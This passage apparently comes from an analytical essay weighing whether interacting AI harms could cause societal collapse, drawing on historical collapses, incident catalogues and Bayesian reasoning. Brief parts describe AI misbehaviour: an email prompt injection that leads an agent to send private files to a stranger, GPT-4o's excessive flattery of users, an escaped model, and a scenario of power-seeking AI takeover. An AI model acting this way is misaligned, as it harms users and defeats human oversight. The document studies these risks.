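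Some of the best evidence comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Rage against the Machines* (2020) that parishes with more of these machines had more riots. The effect was stronger where the enclosure of common land had already impoverished workers, and weaker where they could find other jobs. The harms from automation and enclosure therefore interacted. But the state did not collapse, and Parliament passed a major electoral reform in 1832, partly from fear of further unrest.

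Graduates who can't find a first job because of AI would resemble Turchin's frustrated elites. But it is uncertain how much AI has contributed to the fall in hiring of young people, and no known case links AI job losses to unrest that weakened a government.

Bales's second mechanism, exhausted institutions, has stronger evidence. He points out that Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity at the pandemic's peaks. In *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (2021), Kadri and colleagues estimated that about 5,900 of 25,300 deaths were potentially due to hospitals having too many Covid patients at once. If so, the strain increased deaths by about 30 per cent. That is a terrible toll, but the premise is that the total harm is *much* greater than the sum of the separate harms, and 30 per cent is modest by that standard.

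The outage at the US National Security Agency may be an early example involving AI. One official linked it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had helped find. The damage was confined to one agency, but the Bank of England said in its July report that financial firms will have to patch much more often, even if defenders stay ahead of attackers, and that this will lead to more errors and disruption.

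The third possibility is that rich and powerful people escape the harms and so do little about them. Someone with a private doctor has less reason to worry about an AI failure at a public hospital. Bales cites Diamond's argument that insulated elites contributed to past collapses, but this argument rests on judgments about a few historical cases. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page give more systematic evidence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a study of 1,779 proposed policy changes. After accounting for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on which proposals became policy. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree about most policies.

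No AI case clearly shows elites ignoring a harm because they were safe from it. Some of the most prominent victims have been powerful, including an intelligence agency and the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This mechanism fits job losses and faulty welfare decisions better than cyberattacks or market crashes.

Finally, false information could make it harder for people to agree on a problem or follow good advice. In *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Vaccination Intent in the UK and USA* (2021), Loomba and colleagues tested how false claims about Covid vaccines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. Seeing the claims reduced the share of people who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points in each country. The experiment measured intentions rather than vaccinations, but it shows how misinformation could make an epidemic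 worse.

After Hurricane Helene struck North Carolina in 2024, rumours about federal aid spread online alongside AI-made pictures of victims. Relief workers briefly stopped going door to door in some areas after reports of threats. The rumours did not depend on AI, though, so this is weak evidence that AI has hindered a disaster response.

### Interactions that reduce harm

One harm can also make later harms smaller. In 1937 an American medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 people. The scandal led Congress to pass a law the following year requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In the early 1960s a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

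AI harms can lead to regulation too. In 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl. She and her family campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act. The act, which became law in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is too early to say how much harm the law has prevented. Slow harms are less likely to lead to such laws, because they rarely produce a victim whose story persuades legislators.

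AI can also directly add to an institution's capacity instead of exhausting it. The best example is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44 per cent, which freed radiologists' time.

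The trial did not test what happens when the AI fails after radiologists have come to depend on it. In an invented example from colonoscopy, AI helps doctors find adenomas in 30 more of every 1,000 patients while it is running, but lost skill makes them miss adenomas in 60 more of every 1,000 while it is not. Patients gain overall unless the system is down more than a third of the time. But all the losses come during outages, possibly at many hospitals at once, so an average can hide a loss of resilience.

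AI can help defenders fix software flaws, but it can also find flaws faster than people can deal with them. The Bank of England's July report gives an example of the benefit, saying that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. Criminals can't use a bug once it is fixed. But by 22 May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and the company had reported 1,596 of them, or 7 per cent, to the people who maintain it. Some of the rest may be false alarms. The number of real flaws left unfixed is a better measure of danger than the number found, and it could rise or fall.

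AI might even improve public knowledge. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a chatbot with different instructions could have argued for the theory.

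### What would measure the net effect

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers on AI's large-scale risks to society and sorts the risks into 13 categories. It says the connections between these risks suggest "potential amplification effects", but it does not assess how plausible any of the risks are. No one has measured whether the combined effect of AI's harms and benefits makes a society more or less able to cope with a shock.

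Researchers could start with a shock that hits many similar places at once, such as a large software outage. Using records from before and after the outage, they would compare deaths, cancelled operations and days to recovery at hospitals that rely heavily on AI and hospitals that don't. AI would have made the shock worse if the heavy users suffered more, and added resilience if they recovered sooner. To test whether one harm changes the effect of another, researchers would need to compare places with neither harm, each harm alone, and both. They would also have to count AI's benefits on ordinary days.

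Estimating *R* would require records of which failure caused which. Harm catalogues mostly list incidents one by one, so a cascade of ten failures can appear as ten unrelated entries or as one. In finance, the Financial Stability Board said in October 2025 that limited data made it particularly hard to monitor dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

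It is also unclear how much automation raises the chance that a failure will do harm before anyone can stop it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, discuss Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 per cent, but they assumed the key probability, which they say researchers still need to estimate from real cases.

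The Bank of England has begun to test for one interaction, the tendency of AI trading agents to copy one another or react in the same way. It is using scenarios and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). These could show whether a market of similar agents is less stable than a mixed one, although the answer will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

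## Whether a damaged society recovers

A society might recover even if AI's harms made one another much worse. The non-recovery premise is that it might not recover for years, or ever. There is plenty of historical evidence about societies that broke down and what followed, but none of it comes from a worldwide collapse.

### How states end

Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at Cambridge University, created the largest dataset on how long states last, the Mortality of States index (MOROS). *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by coercion and impose rules on them.

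Kemp's history of collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), gives the average lifespan of a state as 326 years. A few very long-lived states, such as the Byzantine Empire, pull that average up. Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* puts the median lifespan of premodern societies at about 200 years.

Kemp says that most states did not end in societal collapse. An end date in MOROS, the dataset he built at the Cambridge research centre CSER, can mark the ruin of a whole society, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. CSER warns users that the dataset does not separate these cases. A stricter version counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years, but a conquered country can still bring in its harvests.

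MOROS also leaves out city-states and 30 societies whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), three of the most famous examples in writing about collapse. The dataset therefore can't show how often societies collapsed or how many recovered.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a rough idea of how states end, using a computer simulation of the Old World. In the simulation, 30 per cent of states broke down from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires broke down from within, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them. A neighbour that annexes a state may keep its roads and courts going, but after a worldwide breakdown there would be no neighbour to do so.

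### Do states grow fragile with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) studied 324 premodern states using methods that normally measure the risk of death in ageing people. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. The pattern in states appeared in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties seldom lasted more than about 300 years.

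If states grew more fragile with age, a drought or invasion that a young state would survive could end an old one. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) that such shocks are often "just triggers". This fits the accumulation argument, in which slow damage matters because it affects how much harm a later shock does. Environmental damage and growing inequality might explain the ageing, but the study measured only when states ended, and lifespans alone cannot show whether either explanation is right.

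Whether states become more likely to end as they age is also uncertain. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer study has far more cases, but it draws on MOROS, which includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. It may therefore omit many states that ended when their founder died, which would make young states look safer than they were.

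The result is hard to apply to modern countries. Germany could be about 155, 77 or 36 years old, depending on whether one counts from unification, the founding of West Germany or reunification. The premodern states also had no vaccines, central banks or foreign aid. Scheffer accepts that today's societies differ in many ways, but says we can't expect them to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones.

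### Inequality and the companies that build AI

Kemp argues that large societies cause their own collapse. He calls them Goliaths, meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that let them grow: resources that rulers can easily see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Those at the top then compete for status and extract more from everyone else, until a rebellion or an outside shock makes the society collapse.

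One of his examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement of similar-sized mud-brick houses in what is now Turkey. It stayed remarkably equal for about 1,000 years. Then its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries everyone had left.

According to Wismayer, signs of rising inequality came before decline in almost every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every ancient state eventually ended, so a rise in inequality at any time would have come before the end. Assessing the link would also require knowing how often inequality rose and the society carried on. A mathematical model in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) does show how inequality could lead to collapse. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can suddenly bring down a state once enough political inequality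 has built up. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test the model against.

Kemp also argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off. People in the western Roman Empire were eventually eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after it fell. He says that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, maternal deaths dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. But famine killed more than 200,000 Somalis in 1991 and 1992, before these improvements could help them. *The people's history of collapse*, a sympathetic review of Kemp's book, adds that Rome's fall hurt many of its people because they had come to depend on a large market of specialised producers.

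Kemp finds it strange that the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Wismayer, summarizing the book, writes more harshly that AI's makers talk about that danger while lobbying governments to obstruct regulation. Kemp sees AI as the latest of many arms races and thinks making AI systems controllable will not be enough if nobody deals with what drives such races. He considers data a modern equivalent of grain, something the powerful can take and store.

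He thinks the most likely future for today's global society is "self-termination", a self-inflicted collapse. But he also describes a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithms crush democracy and freedom and rulers have more control than ever.

### Societies that reformed

Peter Turchin reports in *End Times* that about 60 per cent of roughly 100 past crises ended with the death of the state, through conquest or fragmentation. The other states survived, though many went through a civil war or revolution first. He counts Britain during the Chartist campaign for working men's votes and Russia in the 1860s as successes, because reform helped both avoid a revolution. The tsar freed Russia's serfs in 1861, but a revolution still ended the monarchy in 1917.

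*Navigating Polycrisis* (Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) compares societies that faced similar environmental stress but fared differently. The Ottoman Empire lasted three more centuries after severe droughts and rebellions around 1600. People left Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, during a ninth-century drought but regrouped in smaller communities nearby. These few selected cases show that recovery is possible, but not how common it is. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the ageing study, says in a University of Exeter press release that societies that pulled through crises "had to reinvent themselves".

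A society may get some warning before a major change. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied eight centuries of yearly building and climate records from the American Southwest. Pueblo societies drastically changed their beliefs, customs and architecture five times in that period, and four of those changes followed a loss of resilience. A system that is losing resilience often takes longer to return to normal after small disturbances. A similar test for AI would be whether hospitals, banks and power companies recover more slowly from minor failures as they come to depend on it.

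Pueblo peoples still live in the region, so their society survived the end of their ancestors' way of life. Reform does not always last, though. At Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, people tore down a temple linked to human sacrifice and spent the city's wealth on housing and other improvements. An oligarchy later regained power, and the city burned.

### Would a connected world recover?

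Past collapses were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that this history is evidence against an irreversible collapse caused by AI. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly integrated than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly have global effects, unlike in past collapses.

The end of the Bronze Age is a partial counterexample, though it supports her reasoning. Around 1200 BCE a network of states in the eastern Mediterranean and Near East began to break down, and several fell in less than a century. They had depended on one another for food and for the tin they needed to make bronze, so failures in one state spread to others. But Egypt and Assyria survived in weakened form, and new states and cities eventually grew up across the region.

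Connectedness can explain why many societies might fail together, but it does not explain why none would recover. A collapse would itself cut many of the links, so that later failures in one region would do less harm to the others. Suppose that ten regions have collapsed and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of rebuilding in any century. The chance that none has rebuilt is:

*after one century:* 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

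*after three centuries:* 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.1%

These figures are invented, and the regions would not be independent if something held them all back, such as a ruined climate or weapons that were still operating.

Kemp gives a better reason to worry about recovery than connectedness alone. He compares progress to climbing a ladder whose rungs disappear as one climbs, so a fall from higher up does more damage. An early farmer who left a failing city could grow food elsewhere or forage, but few city dwellers today could do either. Modern survivors would have printed books, metal to salvage and an understanding of germs, but nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh that weakness.

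### The pandemic as a test

Kasirzadeh's example of rapid global spread is COVID-19. The virus reached almost every country within months and disrupted work, schools, travel and supply chains. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times.

For most people, basic functions kept working or recovered after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 and then grew by about 6 per cent in 2021, passing its 2019 level. Governments kept collecting taxes and paying pensions, and power stations kept running. The recovery was very uneven, and the World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million more people into extreme poverty in 2020.

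International connections also helped people recover. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020. The German company BioNTech used the sequence to design a vaccine, which it developed with the American company Pfizer. Britain approved the vaccine that December. In a modelling study, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

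Sri Lanka had less money to spare when the pandemic ended most of its foreign tourism, having already weakened its finances with large tax cuts. In 2022 it ran out of foreign currency for fuel and medicine and defaulted on its debts, and protesters drove out the president. India supplied about $4 billion in emergency support, and the International Monetary Fund later agreed to lend about $3 billion. The economy was growing again by the second half of 2023.

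The pandemic therefore supports Kasirzadeh's claim about how fast a shock can spread, but is evidence against inferring that a worldwide shock will cause a worldwide collapse. It was a fairly favourable test of recovery, because Covid killed less than 1 per cent of the people it infected, most of those who died were past working age, and farms, factories and power lines were undamaged. A pandemic that killed a large share of engineers and nurses, or a cyberattack that destroyed equipment faster than factories could replace it, would be much harder to recover from. After such a shock, countries might also have nothing left to lend one another.

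### Losing influence while institutions keep running

Some of the worst outcomes that writers predict from AI involve no collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), CBS News quotes a researcher who calls this "a civilization-scale problem".

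Their argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. But institutions also need people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more. If AI removed it, three things could happen:

- Economy: about 60 per cent of American national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.
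- Culture: an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas for one another, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without human followers.
- State: governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep enough people on their side. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might resemble one that lives off oil and can afford to ignore its citizens.

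Each loss could make the others worse. For example, voters might ask the state to tax AI companies and distribute the money, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could be richer and safer than today but have little say in what happens. This would not be a societal collapse, because basic functions would still work. In absolute disempowerment, which is more extreme, people struggle to afford food or land because AI systems can pay more for them. This would be a collapse if most people could no longer get food by any means, even if the economy were growing fast.

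One objection is that an institution can stop needing people's labour without ignoring their wishes. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. People could also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions to show whether the process is under way. So far, total employment has held up even in the American occupations most exposed to AI, which is some evidence that employers still need people.

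Kulveit and colleagues see collapse partly as a limit on how badly institutions can treat people. Past systems relied on people, so those that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work instead, a system that didn't meet those needs might last indefinitely.

### Bales's three end states

Bales also thinks interacting AI harms could end in something other than a breakdown. He describes three possible end states and calls all of them speculative.

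The first is an extreme concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI and use them to gain more power. Autonomous weapons and surveillance help them keep it, while disinformation makes it harder for others to organise against them.

The second is a systemic loss of control, which resembles gradual disempowerment. Organisations hand decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to competitors. The systems then pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of things people care about more.

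The third is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis, but doesn't try to show that AI would want to take over. AI systems might by then control much of the economy and the armed forces, so they would need less ability and less ambition to seize the rest. People would also be worse at noticing the danger and agreeing on a response.

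The end state closest to societal collapse gets only a footnote, in which Bales says that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war. The outcomes differ in what happens to basic functions and to people's control:

| Outcome | Basic functions | Who has control | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse | Broken for most people | Often nobody | Long failures of food, power or health care |
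| Relative disempowerment | Working, perhaps better than before | People in name, AI increasingly in practice | AI making more of the important decisions |
| Extreme concentration of power | Can keep working | A small group | Fewer people controlling AI, wealth and weapons |
| AI takeover | Depends on what the AI does | AI systems | AI systems seeking power and escaping control |

### Why a surveillance state is not a collapse

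A government that can watch everyone, collect taxes and arrest its opponents is strong. If it also keeps food and electricity flowing, its society is further from collapse than one with a weak government and failing services, however cruelly the government treats people. The mass detentions in Xinjiang, for instance, are not evidence that Chinese society is breaking down.

Evidence for one outcome can count against the other, so the two kinds of evidence should not be added together to support one prediction. If AI surveillance reduces unrest, as the research on Chinese local authorities suggests, it makes a breakdown of order less likely and a lasting dictatorship more likely. A long series of blackouts that a government could not fix would suggest that it was losing capacity rather than gaining total control.

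AI could both weaken states and strengthen them, in different places or at different times. Bales suggests that AI might first weaken a state enough to allow an authoritarian coup, and that the new rulers might then use AI to build a very strong state. The reverse is also possible, since in Lawson and Oak's model a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Supporting either sequence would take evidence that each stage happens and that the first leads to the second.

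East Germany had one of the most intensive surveillance systems in history. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The state was gone within a year, but West Germany absorbed it and East Germans did not go hungry. The regime had depended on police and soldiers who could decide not to shoot. If AI replaced them, a government like East Germany's might last much longer.

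## What the record of harms can and cannot show about collapse

Two people can accept every entry in a catalogue of AI harms, including cases where AI led police to arrest the wrong people or helped hackers break into companies, and still disagree about whether these harms make a collapse more likely. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Wet pavement, for example, is good evidence of rain on most streets, but poor evidence on a street that cleaners hose down every morning.

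### How much a rising count should change a person's mind

Applying this rule requires a definite claim. "AI could cause a collapse" is hard to test, because almost nothing that happens would contradict it. A more definite version is that AI will be a main cause of societal collapse in at least one country by 2050. Suppose a reader gives this a 5 per cent chance. Bayes' rule shows how a new observation should change that figure:

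*new belief* = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the starting belief, *a* is the chance of the observation if the claim is true, and *b* is its chance if the claim is false. With invented numbers, the results are:

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of recorded incidents rises | 95% | 90% | 5.3% |
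| A distinctive sign appears | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| The distinctive sign does not appear | 50% | 90% | 3% |

The rising count of harms is only weak evidence for the claim, because people are using AI much more and the count was likely to rise whether or not the claim is true. A count that failed to rise would be more informative. The chance of that would be 5 per cent if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false, so belief in the claim would fall from about 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

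A sign of collapse is distinctive if it would be surprising in a society that was absorbing the harms. For example, hospitals and power companies that depend heavily on AI might take longer each year to recover from ordinary failures, while similar organisations that use little AI did not. Finding this would raise belief in an AI-caused collapse about fourfold, and failing to find it after looking should lower that belief.

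Several weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each as weak as the rising count, would raise belief from 5 to about 8 per cent. Catalogues that all collect the same news stories are not independent, so ten of them are closer to one observation than to ten.

People disagree most about the second column of percentages. Someone who thinks a rise had only a 50 per cent chance if the claim is false should, after seeing one, give the claim a probability of about 9 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of a rise even if the claim is false seems more reasonable, because AI use has grown so fast and the catalogues depend so much on news coverage.

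### Four years without a collapse

No society has collapsed because of AI in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the chance of such a collapse is the same every year, call it *q*, then the chance of four years without one is (1 − *q*)⁴. Statisticians often reject a value if it would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives this test is:

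*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four years without a collapse rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance of collapse above about 53 per cent. Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, so the record is consistent with almost everyone's estimate. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 per cent would take almost 300 years without a collapse.

Counting countries separately lowers the upper limit on the risk for each country, but not on the risk of a collapse somewhere in the world. With about 195 countries, four years give 780 country-years without a collapse caused by AI, and the upper limit falls to about 0.4 per cent per country per year. If each country ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one collapse somewhere in a given year would again be about 53 per cent. The countries are also not really separate tests, since many of them depend on the same few AI companies.

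The assumption of a constant chance also does not fit the accumulation argument, in which damage builds up for years before anything breaks. If the claim about 2050 is true, there might still be a 98 per cent chance that the first four years would be quiet, so the quiet would lower belief in the claim only from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. But supporters can't count the quiet as evidence for it, because quiet is at least as likely if the claim is false.

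### Many small events and a few large ones

Scientists can sometimes count small events to estimate how often large ones happen. In most regions, earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 are about ten times as common as those of at least magnitude 6. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, researchers might be able to use the thousands of small ones in the catalogues to estimate how often to expect a huge one.

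If a catalogue listed 1,000 incidents, each with at least one victim, and incidents became ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in victims, about 100 of them would have ten or more victims. At that rate, one incident in a million would have a million or more victims. If incidents instead became 15 times rarer at each step, about 67 of the 1,000 would have ten or more victims, and about one incident in 11 million would have a million or more.

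An incomplete catalogue could easily hide the difference between 67 and 100. If journalists missed about a third of the incidents with fewer than ten victims, the steeper pattern would look just like the shallower one. The estimate for the largest incidents would then be wrong by a factor of 11.

The pattern may also change at sizes that nobody has yet observed. Official forecasts for the coast of north-eastern Japan once allowed for earthquakes of little more than magnitude 8. The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9, and its tsunami overwhelmed sea walls built for smaller waves.

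The largest harms from AI would probably have different causes from the common ones, so even perfect counts of small harms would leave the likelihood of the worst cases uncertain. For example, a thousand more false citations in court filings would not change the chance that an AI-enabled attack disables a power grid.

### When near misses help

Srivastava and Sah, who studied the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital, divide expected loss into three factors:

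*expected loss* = *chance of failure* × *chance that a failure causes harm* × *average severity of the harm*

Near misses can improve the estimates of the first two factors, because in a near miss something fails without causing harm. They are less useful for estimating severity. The formula is easy to misuse. Srivastava and Sah treat Knight's actual loss of $440 million as its expected loss, and infer that its software update had a 98 per cent chance of failing. One accident isn't enough to establish that probability. If the firm had made 100 similar updates and only one had failed, the chance would have been nearer 1 per cent.

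Nuclear engineers have a better method. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that analyses "precursors", events that could have led to serious damage to a reactor's core. Its analysts calculate the chance that a real event, such as a pump failure, would have led to core damage given the safeguards that still worked. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

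In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage. Analysts can add such figures. Fifty precursors, each with a 1 in 500 chance of leading to an accident, would amount to 0.1 expected accidents, even if none had happened.

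An earlier event at the same plant shows what can happen when people ignore a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned his colleagues that this could happen again, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

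Precursor analysis works because engineers know the steps that lead from a stuck valve to a meltdown and have data on how often each safeguard fails. Nobody has comparable knowledge or data for the steps from an AI incident to societal collapse. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss for something worse, but no one can calculate the chance that it would have led to a long blackout, let alone widespread hunger.

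The method could work for smaller questions, such as how likely an escaped model is to reach the controls of a power station. Investigators would need to know which safeguards failed, which held and why. They would also need to choose the right events. The Iberian blackout, in which AI had no part, was probably closer to a collapse than any recorded incident involving a chatbot.

### What the catalogues are for

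Few writers treat the number of incidents in a catalogue as a measure of how near collapse is. Remmelt Ellen comes close to treating present harms as signs of a breakdown already under way, but he relies on charges against AI companies rather than on incident counts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue more carefully in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the harms of existing AI, besides doing direct damage, may make other existential risks worse. They call their paper a first step and suggest that others estimate the likelihood of the different ways this could happen.

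On this view, an entry about election propaganda or a faulty welfare decision could record an early stage of something much larger or an ordinary harm from a new technology. The early entries would look much the same in either case. A catalogue of car accidents begun in 1900 would have grown alarmingly for decades, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year, but they have not made societies collapse.

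Other researchers want catalogues mainly to stop the same failure from happening twice. Sean McGregor gave this purpose for the AI Incident Database in his 2021 paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. People can use catalogues this way without taking a view on collapse, because learning from a wrongful arrest is worthwhile whether or not society is in danger.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failures into problems with the system, problems with its context and errors in how it processes information. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send private files to a stranger. Weak filtering is a system problem, the malicious email is part of the context, and the processing error is that the agent treated the email as an order from its user. To identify these causes, investigators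 need logs of what the agent did, documents about how it works and information about its tools, which public databases rarely have.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users excessively, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI thought that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem in combination. This interaction took place inside one product, and the company could undo it. A catalogue entry that recorded only the flattery would leave out how the changes had combined.

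Mengesha and colleagues also want catalogues to guide regulators. In their scheme, a harm is "escalating" if harm per use is growing and use is not falling, and it needs urgent action. A harm is "mitigating" if use is growing while each use becomes safer, and it needs continued monitoring. They leave a harm unclassified when the data are too poor. A regulator could use these labels to decide where to send inspectors, but a country might have several escalating harms and still be far from collapse.

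A third position puts more weight on how institutions cope. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, and set out its worldview. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. They consider existing institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it "must become central".

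If institutions adopt AI slowly, societies may have more time to correct harms than the premise of an AI race implies. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system has that long to discover its faults. But this protects people only from harms that depend on organisations adopting AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, and a hospital that is slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to fix its software. Slow institutional change therefore offers more protection against job losses than against cyberattacks.

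Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific benefits and harms and propose ways to improve resilience. The most useful part of an incident report for that work would be its account of what happened after the failure, such as who noticed it, how long the repair took and whether anyone had a backup.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that arguing about collapse or extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial making this argument. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debate about such risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

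*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then made people worry. Even if the talk did attract money, the objection would still need evidence that the money reduced attention to present harms.

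The best evidence on individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

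The headlines about existential risk worked as intended. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes, compared with the group that read nothing, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
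| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

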